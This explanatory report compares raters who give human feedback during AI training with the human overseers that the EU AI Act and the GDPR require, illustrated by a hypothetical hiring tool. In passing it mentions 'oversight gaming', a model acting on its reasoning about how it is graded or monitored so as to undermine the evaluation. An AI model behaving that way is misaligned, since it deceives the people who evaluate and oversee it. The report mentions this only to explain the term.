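# Human oversight in law and human feedback in AI training: what each does and whether either works as lawmakers intend

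## Two ways of involving people in an AI system

In human feedback, people called raters compare or score a model's outputs during training, and the developer adjusts the model towards the outputs they approve of. Human oversight happens later, when an organisation is using the finished system. The organisation may assign a person, called an overseer, to monitor the system's outputs, with the power to disregard or override them or to stop the system.

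Human oversight is a legal duty in the European Union. Article 14 of the AI Act, which Baum and Laux call the first major AI regulation (*Constitutive vs. Corrective*, 2026), requires it for high-risk systems, which include software for hiring and credit scoring. Human feedback is an engineering method developers use to make models follow instructions and behave acceptably. Yet engineers, lawyers and companies often use the same words for both, and both are meant to address the same worry, that a machine will make decisions about people with nobody supervising it.

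A hypothetical case shows how separate the two activities are. A developer trains a general-purpose language model with feedback from human raters. A software company then builds the model into a tool that ranks job applicants and sells the tool to employers. A hospital group buys it and uses it to rank the 300 applicants for a post in its payroll office. A personnel officer there works with the rankings.

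### What a rater does

The developer first trains the model on a very large body of text, which makes it fluent but not yet a dependable assistant. Raters then compare pairs of the model's answers. For example, a rater might see a request to summarise a CV for a hiring manager, with one answer that is short and confident and another that is longer and mentions a two-year gap in the applicant's employment. The rater picks the better answer and moves on to the next pair.

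Companies usually hire for this work indirectly. Anthropic's *System Card* for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, says the company engages workers through data-work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Preference selection is the choice between answers just described, and adversarial testing means trying to provoke the model into bad behaviour. The arrangement seems to have stayed the same since. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards as they appear, reported no meaningful differences in the training section for the next version.

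The rater sees little besides the text. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) describes why this is a problem for chatbots that answer people in mental distress. The consequences of an answer unfold over months and years, "invisible at evaluation time", and an answer that helps one user may harm another who differs in ways the rater cannot observe. The CV summary has the same problem in a milder form. A rater who preferred the short, confident version will usually never learn whether an employer relied on a summary like it, or what happened to the applicant.

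The best-known way of turning such choices into a trained model is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It has three steps:

1. Raters compare pairs of outputs, and the developer records which output they preferred.
2. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, on these choices until it can predict what raters would prefer. It gives any output a score.
3. The original model produces new outputs, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the original model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely.

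Developers use a reward model because people can often recognise a good output even when they can't easily write down a formula for one. Jafari and colleagues make this point in general terms, and it applies to CV summaries. The reward model learns from raters' judgements and applies them to outputs that no rater has seen. Some developers skip the reward model and train the AI model directly on the raters' recorded choices, which is called direct preference optimisation. Others use human labels to build safety classifiers, filters that separate acceptable from unacceptable content.

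In all these versions, a rater's choice is one data point among many and does not approve or block anything. A bad choice shifts the model very slightly for everyone who uses it afterwards, but it does not immediately harm any particular applicant. A conscientious rater cannot rescue a particular applicant either.

### Rewards that do not come from raters

Having people compare a model's answers is now only one way to train it. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes three sources of reward in reinforcement learning for language models. The first is human feedback. The second is an automatic check, common in mathematics and programming, where a computer can compare an answer with a known solution. The third is a rubric, a list of explicit criteria that an AI judge applies one by one. The training software then combines the results into a single score.

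A rubric for the CV summary might include the criteria that the text mentions every qualification the post requires and does not guess the applicant's age. Rubrics are used for tasks like this because there is no answer key. According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), reward models built on preferences suit almost any task but need preference data and can be opaque, while checkable rewards are reliable but need outcomes that a program can check. Rubrics extend explicit scoring to open-ended work, but the scores depend heavily on the judge.

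The judge itself may learn from other models. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) has several of the strongest available models score each sample response against the rubric, takes the median score for each criterion, and trains the AI judge to reproduce those medians. The judge then supplies the rewards for training another model. This is nearly pure AI feedback. *EnGRICH* (2026) describes a mixed arrangement, in which people write critiques for a limited set of examples and a model learns from them what to look for, then produces criteria for examples that have no human critique.

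The leading companies list the human and synthetic sources they use in training, but not the proportions. Anthropic lists crowd workers and synthetic data from other models, and describes the aim of the later training as behaviour in line with a written "constitution". OpenAI trains its reasoning models through reinforcement learning and, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), teaches them its Model Spec, a statement of how its models should behave, through a large and varied set of worked examples. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), produced under the AI Act, gives more detail. It lists conversations from ChatGPT and the coding product Codex (subject to users' settings and opt-outs), synthetic data from three earlier GPT models, and material that experienced professionals helped to create to represent real office work. The sections on training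 give no figure for how much of the reward comes from human judgement.

People are still involved in this process, though many now work at an earlier stage. A program can verify that a sum is right, but someone has to decide whether to reward brevity or consistency as well, and by how much. So for the applicant-ranking tool, "humans trained this model" could mean that raters made thousands of comparisons, or that people wrote a few pages of principles and much of the scoring was automatic. An employer who buys the tool can't tell which from the documents just described.

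### What an overseer does

Under the AI Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market, while a deployer uses the system under its own authority. In the example, the software company is the provider of the ranking tool and the hospital group is the deployer. The raters worked through a platform for a third organisation, the developer of the underlying model, which is two commercial steps away from the payroll office.

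The personnel officer opens one application and sees that the tool has ranked it 212th out of 300, perhaps with a short paragraph of reasons. The officer can read the CV, compare it with the requirements of the post, and reject the ranking. If something seems wrong with the tool in general, the officer may be able to suspend it. A correction changes the outcome for this applicant, but it doesn't change the underlying model unless somebody passes it on and a company uses it for retraining.

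The officer's role depends on what happens if they do nothing. If no letter goes out until the officer approves the list, the process cannot produce a decision without them, and Baum and Laux compare a person in this position to a gate. If the tool instead sends rejections to the bottom 200 at midnight unless the officer steps in, the officer is a switch, able to redirect a process that runs without them. Baum and Laux argue that human oversight in the legal sense belongs with the switch, and that it requires more than a position in the process. An overseer must be "systematically prepared" to monitor the system and intervene, and must be able to do so, in order to reduce the risks substantially. On their account, an officer who must click "approve" 300 times and does so without reading is a gate but not an overseer.

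Baum and Laux propose this distinction to make the terms clearer, and say they are not interpreting the Act's wording. It is useful because it separates being necessary to a decision from being able to correct one. In practice, the two roles can overlap. The same officer may both approve the shortlist and watch for faults in the tool, and Baum and Laux warn that a person who has to keep a process moving may lose the distance needed to criticise it. Oversight can also come late. Someone who reads the week's logs on a Friday is too late to stop decisions that have already taken effect, but can change the settings for the following week.

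Side by side, the two jobs in the example look like this:

| | Rater | Overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | A worker whom the model's developer engages, often through a data-work platform | A personnel officer whom the employer assigns |
| When | During training, before the employer uses the tool | While the employer is using the tool |
| On what | Two outputs that answer the same request | One applicant's ranking |
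| With what information | The request, the two outputs and the developer's instructions; usually nothing about later consequences | The application, the ranking, any reasons the tool displays, and knowledge of the post |
| With what authority | To state a preference | To disregard or override the ranking, or to stop the tool |
| What changes | The model's general behaviour, slightly, for all later users | This applicant's result; the model stays as it was |

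### Automation bias

An overseer with full authority may still fail to use it. The best-known reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad review of research on AI risks, adds that people with this bias discount information that contradicts the machine. Lawmakers knew of the problem. Article 14 mentions automation bias by name, as Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note with some surprise in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*.

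It leads to two kinds of error, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) defines. People commit an error of commission when they follow incorrect advice. For example, the tool ranks a well-qualified bookkeeper 212th because her job titles are in Polish, and the officer turns her down. People commit an error of omission when they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. For example, the tool ranks an applicant third without a warning, and the officer does not notice that the professional certificate in the file expired four years ago.

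The difference matters when measuring oversight. The officer can avoid the error of commission only by disagreeing with something on the screen, while avoiding the error of omission requires looking for something the screen does not show, which means doing part of the work the employer bought the tool to save.

### One vocabulary for two activities

The phrase "human in the loop" causes most of the confusion. Baum and Laux open with two of its uses in computer science. In one, a learning system repeatedly selects the training examples with the most uncertain predictions, and a human annotator labels them. In the other, a manager can, at least in theory, override an algorithmic hiring recommendation. The annotator and the manager roughly correspond to the rater and the overseer in the payroll example, but the same phrase is used for both.

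*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to three fields. The idea of an operator who must prevent unintended harm comes from aviation. The idea of a person who authorises a consequential action comes from debates about autonomous weapons, and that of a person whose interactions serve as training material comes from machine learning. The paper's definition of the human-in-the-loop approach covers all three roles, with people giving feedback, validating outputs, making decisions or labelling data.

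"Oversight" has spread in a similar way. AI safety researchers use "scalable oversight" to mean methods that help people judge models more capable than themselves. Most of that work concerns evaluation and training and involves no overseer in the legal sense. OpenAI uses "oversight gaming" in its GPT-6 Astra card for cases where a model acts on its reasoning about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored, in a way that undermines the evaluation. Here "oversight" covers grading and reward, which belong to training and testing, as well as monitoring, which continues while the model is in use.

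Suppose the software company promises a "human in the loop" in its brochure. The hospital group might think this means that somebody checks the rankings, when the company only meant that raters helped train the model. Or suppose a regulator asks for evidence of human oversight and receives statistics on how often raters agreed with each other. Everyone may be honest in both cases, but no one has looked at the file of the applicant ranked 212th.

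Some of the blurring arises because the two roles can overlap. If the tool sends the officer's approvals and rejections back to the software company, and the company trains on them, the officer has also become a rater, possibly without knowing it. Mitchell and colleagues describe a potential feedback loop of this kind with AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own. A tired overseer quickly approves whatever reads smoothly, the developer treats the approval as a sign of success, and training then favours outputs that are easy to approve without close checking. Raters also influence the officer's work, since their preferences among summaries help shape what the officer later has to judge.

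### What lawmakers want, and what could show whether they get it

Lawmakers who require human involvement want people to catch errors in individual cases, be able to intervene when a system goes wrong, and be answerable for the outcome. They also want the affected person, here the applicant, to receive individual consideration. This report examines whether human oversight or human feedback achieves any of these aims, and under what conditions.

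No single kind of evidence can settle whether human oversight or human feedback works as lawmakers intend. Legal texts show what lawmakers asked for and whom they made responsible. Researchers can use formal models to predict what reviewers and raters would do under stated assumptions about effort, knowledge and incentives, so the predictions are only as good as the assumptions. In controlled experiments, researchers can plant wrong outputs and measure the share that people approve, called the false acceptance rate, but participants usually know that they are in a study and that no one will lose a job over it.

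Records of systems in real use show what overseers do on an ordinary working day, but often the only figure available is the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change or reject. A low override rate could mean that the tool is excellent or that the officer is inattentive, and telling the two apart requires knowing which rankings were wrong. Trials of remedies, such as having the officer judge an application before seeing the tool's ranking, can test whether changing the officer's working conditions reduces the number of errors that get through.

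## What the law asks of human overseers, and why

The hospital group's ranking tool is high-risk under the AI Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a high-risk use. Having a personnel officer work alongside the software does not change its classification. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that human involvement cannot alter the purpose and area for which a provider intends a system. Human oversight is one of the conditions a high-risk system must meet.

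Article 14 of the Act describes the oversight a provider must make possible, and Article 26 specifies what sort of person the deployer must put in charge of it. Neither article applies yet, but an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already gives the applicant ranked 212th some protection against decisions a machine makes alone.

### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The European Commission's *Article 14* page shows the Act as consolidated on 27 July 2026 and marks no amendments to the article's five paragraphs.

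Under paragraph 1, the software company must design the tool, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively during the period in which it is "in use". Oversight therefore happens while the officer is working with the tool, after training is over. The word "effectively" is the closest the article comes to a standard of success, and much of the later argument about enforcement depends on it.

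The purpose of oversight, under paragraph 2, is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both when the system is used as intended and when it is misused in ways the provider could reasonably foresee. An employer who used a tool built for filling office posts to shortlist surgeons would be a fair example of such misuse. The paragraph singles out risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, so part of the overseer's job is to catch what data checks and accuracy tests have missed.

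Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider could design the screen to show the officer the CV before the ranking, and the deployer could be told to limit how many applications each officer reviews in an hour.

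Paragraph 4 lists five things the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". In the payroll example, the software company must supply the tool in a way that enables the officer to:

1. understand what the tool can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
2. remain aware of the possible tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much (automation bias);
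3. interpret the ranking correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools are available;
4. decide not to use the tool in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. intervene in its operation, or halt it safely with a stop button or a similar procedure.

All five items are abilities, and paragraph 4 doesn't require the officer to open any CVs. A provider could satisfy every item while the officer approves 300 rankings without reading them.

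Paragraph 5 goes further by requiring people to check the output of remote biometric identification systems, such as software that matches faces on camera footage to a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. But EU or national law may drop this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate, and a false match in those fields can lead to a person's detention. The paragraph also doesn't specify whether the second person may see the first one's conclusion before reaching their own. Under Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, automatic entries in the system's logs are sufficient evidence that the two verifications took place.

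### The employer's part

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The European Commission's *Article 26* page also lists the deployer's other duties. The hospital group must monitor the tool according to the provider's instructions, keep its automatic logs for at least six months where it controls them, and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system on them. If it has reason to think the tool presents a risk, it must suspend its use and notify the provider and the authorities.

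"Authority" is the most definite condition in Article 26(2). An officer who needs a director's signature to move the 212th applicant up the list lacks it. "Support" is the vaguest, though it could reasonably include enough time to read a CV. The article sets no maximum caseload or minimum time per case, and Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) lists the lack of organisational provisions, and of any rule on how long oversight should last, among the reasons the Act only partly achieves what people expect of oversight.

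In practice, a deployer may document very little. The IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, reports that teams asked about Article 26(2) point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough. A chart shows who reports to whom, but not whether the payroll officer understands the ranking or has ever reversed one.

A 2026 amendment also weakened a related duty in Article 4. Providers and deployers used to have to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy", meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way. Now they need only take measures to support the development of that literacy, and they do not have to guarantee any particular level in any individual. The training requirement in Article 26(2) still applies, so the amendment has less effect on high-risk systems.

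### When the duties begin

The high-risk rules were due to start applying on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before that date. The official text in the EU's legal database replaces the relevant part of Article 113, and the sections containing Articles 14 and 26 now apply from:

- **2 December 2027** for Annex III systems, the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes hiring and credit scoring;
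- **2 August 2028** for Annex I systems, meaning AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

Recital 40 of the Omnibus attributes the postponement to late technical standards and guidance, and to delays in setting up national authorities. For now, records of human review in European workplaces show what employers do without an Article 14 duty.

Some systems will be exempt from the duty for longer. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market before the starting date only if its design later changes significantly. According to Recital 39, one lawfully sold unit exempts all later units of the same type and model. If the software company sells its first copy in 2026 and leaves the design unchanged, a private employer could buy the same tool in 2029 without having to provide an Article 14 overseer for applicants.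 Tools built on language models tend to change often, so many will probably lose this exemption. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

### Solely automated decisions and the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if that decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Recital 71 gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. An organisation may fully automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

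Much therefore depends on the meaning of "solely". If one click by the payroll officer made a rejection non-automated, any employer could avoid Article 22 by having someone click. The EU's data protection authorities, through the body then called the Article 29 Working Party, rejected that reading in guidelines they revised in 2018. The guidelines say human involvement has to be meaningful and more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. This is stricter than Article 14 in one respect, because it covers what the reviewer does with the file as well as what the reviewer could do.

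The Court of Justice of the European Union applied Article 22 to credit scoring in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A bank had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and the bank had made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, the agency would escape Article 22 because it took no decision, and the bank, even if the article covered its refusal, would generally lack the information needed to explain the score.

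In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier read the ruling broadly. They argue that a decision counts as solely automated if the earlier automated output was decisive for the outcome, even if the person who made the final decision had both the formal and the substantive power to depart from it. They conclude that an employer could comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still make solely automated decisions under the GDPR. The EU's data protection authorities were more hopeful in 2021, when they suggested that qualified human oversight could help ensure compliance with Article 22 of the GDPR.

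On the broad reading, if courts apply SCHUFA's reasoning to hiring, the override rate becomes legal evidence. An officer who follows the ranking in 299 cases out of 300 looks like the bank that refused almost every low scorer. Proving that those 299 rankings were good may not help the employer, because the test concerns dependence on the machine rather than accuracy. However, "draws strongly" is a loose phrase, since the Court set no percentage, and the case involved a score that one company calculated and another used.

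Article 22 has not changed so far. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending it in a separate bill on data law (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. By March 2026 a draft compromise among the member states appeared to omit the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states settled their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported the next day that negotiations between the EU institutions were still to come. In mid-November the *Digitaler Omnibus* page of the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the GDPR amendments as planned.

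### Rules outside the EU

The United Kingdom inherited Article 22 and has since replaced it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. British organisations may now automate most significant decisions, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention. The 212th applicant would be guaranteed human intervention only after being rejected, and only on request.

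California's privacy regulator gives the most concrete of the three definitions. Its rules on automated decision-making technology, adopted in 2025, cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A reviewer counts as human involvement only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision based on that analysis. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions, such as hiring, have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The definition closely resembles the European regulators' test, but it is part of a binding rule rather than guidance.

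South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, is closer in form to the AI Act. It requires businesses to have people manage and supervise "high-impact" AI, which includes systems for evaluating job applicants. It also requires risk management and record-keeping.

### Four aims behind the rules

The four legal aims are drawn from the provisions, their recitals, and scholarship on why people want human oversight, since no law lists all four together. Corrêa and colleagues reviewed that scholarship across several disciplines and found three arguments connecting oversight with fairness: people can correct a system's errors and biases, bear responsibility where a machine cannot, and respond with empathy to individual circumstances. The legal texts support all three, though unevenly, and add a fourth aim, the power to intervene when a system goes wrong.

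Catching errors in individual cases is the purpose of oversight with the firmest basis in the AI Act. Three of the abilities in Article 14(4), monitoring, interpreting and overriding, have little other use. The two-person check in Article 14(5) exists to stop a false match from leading to an arrest or a refusal of entry. Corrêa and colleagues argue that "errors" should include unlawful discrimination, since Article 14(2) covers risks to fundamental rights.

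Intervention is a separate aim because it can apply to the whole system. If the tool starts ranking every applicant with a foreign diploma near the bottom, correcting files one by one is a poor response. The stop button in Article 14(4)(e) and the duty to suspend in Article 26(5) are meant for that situation.

The aim of having an answerable person is harder to find in the AI Act, which does not regulate liability directly. Corrêa and colleagues infer it from how the Act distributes duties. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to choose particular people and give them authority, so there is at least somebody to question. But the Act's fines fall on organisations, and an officer who had eight seconds for each file can be blamed without being able to explain anything. The aim means little unless the person had enough knowledge and power to be fairly held responsible for the decision.

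Individual consideration comes mainly from the GDPR. The rights to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest a decision all depend on someone listening to facts the machine did not have. Corrêa and colleagues give the example of a teacher who talks to a failing pupil and learns of a learning disability or difficulties at home. The AI Act provides a weaker basis for it. Recital 27 connects oversight with human dignity and personal autonomy, but the operative text of Article 14 mentions neither.

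| Aim | Main legal basis | What would show success |
|---|---|---|
| Catching errors in individual cases | AI Act, Articles 14(2), 14(4)(a), (c) and (d), 14(5) | Overseers reject wrong outputs without rejecting many right ones |
| Being able to intervene | AI Act, Articles 14(4)(d) and (e), 26(5) | Overseers notice a failing system and stop it before the harm is done |
| Having an answerable person | AI Act, Article 26(2), by inference; GDPR, Article 22(3) | An identifiable person knew enough, and had enough power, to justify the decision |
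| Individual consideration | GDPR, Article 22(3) and recital 71; AI Act, recital 27 | Somebody weighs the person's own circumstances, including facts the system lacked |

These aims can conflict. Suppose the tool makes fewer mistakes than the officer, and the officer's changes make the shortlist slightly worse on average. Oversight would then fail at the first aim but might still achieve the fourth. Whether that trade-off is acceptable is a political question, and the texts do not rank the aims.

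### The duty to make overseers aware of their own bias

Automation bias threatens the first aim most directly, and it is the only psychological bias the Act names. Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier provision of EU law that explicitly mentions a cognitive bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* traces the drafting history, which does little to explain why the term was included. It was already in the Commission's first draft in April 2021. An opinion of the European Parliament warned that people may come to trust a machine above their own judgement and referred to experiments, but none of that detail reached the final recitals.

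Laux and Ruschemeier's main criticism is that the law places the duty on the provider, while the problem appears at the deployer's premises. Article 14(4)(b) requires the provider to enable the overseer to remain aware of automation bias. According to the psychological research they draw on, the likely causes of this bias include tiredness, conscientiousness, workload, task complexity, training, accountability for outcomes, the social environment, and how the interface presents information. The software company controls the interface and the instructions, but not whether the hospital group gives the officer a morning or a week to get through 300 applications.

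The duty is weak even on the causes within the provider's control, because it concerns awareness of the bias. Suppose the tool shows its ranking in large green figures and hides the CV behind two further clicks. A notice reading "Please remember that you may over-rely on this ranking" would arguably make the officer aware, but the design would still encourage the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat notification as enough to meet the duty. They also note that some effective measures, such as spreading the workload, reduce the bias without raising awareness of it, so the wording leaves out remedies that might work better.

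The Act also overlooks the bias when classifying systems. Under Article 6(3), a system on the Annex III list can escape the high-risk class if the provider's own assessment finds no significant risk. One ground is that the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that a system meant only to support a decision can still sway it, and that nobody checks the provider's assessment before launch. The loophole matters more for tools that give officials suggestions without profiling anyone than for the ranking tool, because Article 6(3) keeps any listed system that profiles people in the high-risk class.

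Interpretation can close part of the gap. Article 26(2) requires "necessary" competence, training and support, and Laux and Ruschemeier argue that what counts as necessary should depend on Article 14. If lawmakers thought automation bias important enough to name, an employer who controls its causes should have to address them. They call this reading plausible but do not present it as settled. A provider could also help by including a caseload limit in its instructions, which deployers must generally follow, but a company selling a time-saving product has little reason to recommend slower work.

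### Could an authority enforce it?

Suppose the Polish-speaking bookkeeper from the earlier example complains after December 2027, and an authority investigates. The logs show that the officer approved all 300 rankings in 40 minutes, about eight seconds each. The provider's manual contains a paragraph on automation bias. A breach of the provider's duties under Article 14 can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, so the provider has a strong reason to contest the case.

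The provider would first argue that it only had to *enable* awareness, and that the manual did so. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this defence because Article 14(1) requires effective oversight, and a measure whose effect nobody has checked cannot meet that standard. Their reading is attractive, but it obliges the authority to show that awareness was lacking or that the bias occurred. Awareness is hard to prove because it is a state of mind, and establishing a bias usually takes many decisions because one wrong approval could have many causes. Re-running the officer's work as an experiment would give better evidence, though Laux and Ruschemeier expect this to be too slow and expensive after the event.

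They conclude that expert testimony is the only workable route for now. A psychologist could examine the information the officer received, the working conditions and the time stamps. Eight seconds per file is strong evidence that the officer did not read the files, but weaker evidence against the software company, because the hospital group decided how much time to allow. The time stamps would probably be more useful to an authority in a case under Article 26(2), where the authority could argue that the employer failed to give the officer the necessary support, without having to prove anything about the officer's state of mind.

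It can also be hard to tell which decisions were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which a provider promises that its hiring tool will select minority groups at no less than 80 per cent of the rate of the most successful group. Ten men and ten women apply, and the tool selects four men and three women. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, which breaches the provider's threshold. Yet the employer may judge the process fair, and EU discrimination law has relied more on context and judicial intuition than on statistical thresholds. The sample is also so small that selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. If provider, employer and court can each apply a different standard of fairness, an authority will struggle to show that overseers accepted an unfair output, let alone that they did so because of automation bias.

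### The case for the weak wording

The best defence of Article 14(4)(b), much of which Laux and Ruschemeier supply themselves, is that the science is unsettled. Researchers do not yet know enough about what causes or cures automation bias in high-risk uses of AI. They also do not know how it interacts with algorithm aversion, the opposite tendency to distrust an algorithm even when it is more accurate than a person. A statute that prescribed particular remedies in 2024 might have written the wrong ones into law for a decade, across systems as different as exam scoring and medical devices.

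A stronger duty could also do harm. If the law punished providers whenever overseers followed bad advice, providers could best protect themselves by casting doubt on all of their product's output. Officers would then reject sound rankings too, which would harm well-qualified applicants. Laux and Ruschemeier think the existing wording pushes providers somewhat in this direction. They suggest that lawmakers may have chosen to tolerate human error as long as decision-making power does not shift to the machine. On that view, a modest duty to keep overseers alert, together with a general requirement that oversight be effective, leaves the details to technical standards that can follow the research. Laux and Ruschemeier want those standards to refer expressly to current research on the bias.

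This justifies keeping detailed remedies out of the statute, but not naming only the provider, since research already points to workload and working conditions, which the employer controls. Leaving out the details also makes the duty depend on documents outside the Act. The Omnibus directs the Commission to issue guidelines on applying both Article 14 and Article 26, which could define "support" in hours and caseloads. If guidelines and standards only repeat the statute, a provider with a paragraph on automation bias in its manual will be able to argue reasonably that it has complied, and the authority will have to rely on the word "effectively" to respond.

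## Whether human feedback in training can count as legal oversight

The software company has to show that people can oversee its ranking tool effectively, but the law doesn't define "effectively". The company might therefore argue that every ranking has human oversight built in because raters' judgements shaped the underlying model.

The argument that human feedback in training counts as legal oversight fails on the current text of Article 14, though it has some support in the article's wording and in the EU documents that preceded it. Feedback can help a provider build an oversight measure, but it can't replace a person who is able to correct the tool while an employer is using it.

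### Where raters stand in the causal chain

The gate and the switch come from Baum and Laux's causal test for classifying human involvement. A person is in the loop, like a gate, if the decision process cannot produce an effective output without them. A person is on the loop, like a switch, if the process runs by default but they could prevent, change or override an output, or alter the process itself.

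A small change in design can move someone from one position to the other. Baum and Laux illustrate this with an older scale of automation. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it carries out the suggestion unless the human objects within a limited time. Baum and Laux see this as a change in kind because the process no longer needs the human, although on the scale it is one more step towards automation.

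Both definitions refer to a particular process. If a training procedure pauses until a rater labels the next example, the rater is in the loop of training. Ranking the 212th applicant is a separate process. It runs without the rater, who may have left the job a year earlier and cannot prevent or change the result. So the rater is neither in nor on the loop of the ranking. The rater has influenced it much as a programmer has, by helping to make the tool.

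An overseer who watches and decides not to intervene also leaves the ranking unchanged. Baum and Laux accept that this watching has no causal effect on the individual output, but it still has value because the overseer would have stopped a faulty one. A rater offers no such protection because nobody shows them the ranking.

Baum and Laux's taxonomy doesn't fit the Act perfectly. They treat human oversight as an on-the-loop role, but Article 14(5) puts people in the loop, because nobody can act on a biometric match until two people confirm it. Baum and Laux could reply that they allow one person to hold both roles. Either way, the people who confirm a match do so while the system is in use, unlike raters.

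### Three times at which a person can correct the tool

Baum and Laux divide on-the-loop involvement into three modes, according to when the person acts. In the synchronous mode, the officer can change a result before it takes effect, but need not do so within seconds. For example, the involvement is synchronous if the officer can go through the week's batch on Friday afternoon and the tool sends its rejections that evening.

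In the asynchronous mode, the officer reads the logs after the letters have gone out, notices that the tool ranks foreign diplomas low, and has the settings changed before the next vacancy. This helps later applicants, but it helps the 212th applicant only if someone reopens the case.

In the anticipatory mode, oversight happens before the tool runs. The hospital group's head of recruitment might instruct the tool not to count employment gaps against applicants and to refer every foreign diploma to the officer. After each round of hiring, the head would check the results and revise the instructions.

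RLHF looks most like the anticipatory mode, which Baum and Laux describe as setting "normative constraints, authorization boundaries, or alignment parameters" before the system operates. Alignment usually means making a model behave as people intend, and RLHF is a standard way to do this.

### The argument from Article 14(3)(a)

A provider could make a respectable case that human feedback in training counts as legal oversight, based on the text that the European Commission publishes. Article 14(3)(a) recognises measures that the provider builds in before the system goes on the market, and paragraph 3 allows a provider to rely on such measures alone. Article 14(1) requires systems to be "designed and developed" for oversight, which also points to the provider's work before launch.

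Good feedback training also reduces risks, which is the purpose paragraph 2 gives to oversight. If raters have taught the model not to guess applicants' ages from their graduation dates, the tool is less likely to discriminate by age. A provider could reasonably argue that if one tired officer's attention counts as oversight, ten thousand careful comparisons by raters should count too.

Article 14(1) also requires that people be able to oversee the system while it is in use, which answers much of the question. The provider must design and develop the system so that someone else can oversee it later. Similarly, a carmaker required to build cars that drivers can brake must install a working brake pedal, however carefully its engineers drove during testing.

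Paragraph 4 explicitly treats the overseer's five abilities as the means of implementing the first three paragraphs, so a built-in measure has to help an overseer do something. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal model of how far courts can enforce penalties for failed oversight, summarises the duty as requiring that a human be able to override. Training a system on raters' past preferences does not give the payroll officer that ability.

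Two details in paragraph 3 also make it harder to count feedback training as oversight. Oversight measures must be commensurate with the context of use, but a general-purpose model has had the same feedback training whether it is used for a payroll vacancy, a recipe or a marketing email. The paragraph also refers to measures built in "by the provider", but in the example the provider is the software company, and another firm trained the model.

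The company could avoid both difficulties by collecting recruiters' feedback and using it to fine-tune the model in-house (train it further for this task). This would not necessarily give the company the legal duties of a model developer. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that not every fine-tuning of a general-purpose model should count as creating a new one. But the company would still have to comply with paragraph 4.

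A narrower version of the argument can succeed. Suppose the company uses recruiters' feedback to train the tool to identify doubtful rankings and send those files to the officer with an explanation. This would help the officer notice anomalies and interpret the output, so the referral function could qualify as a built-in oversight measure, with feedback as the method of building it. To show that it works, the company would need evidence that the tool refers the right files and that the officer can act on them, which the number of comparisons used to train the tool would not provide.

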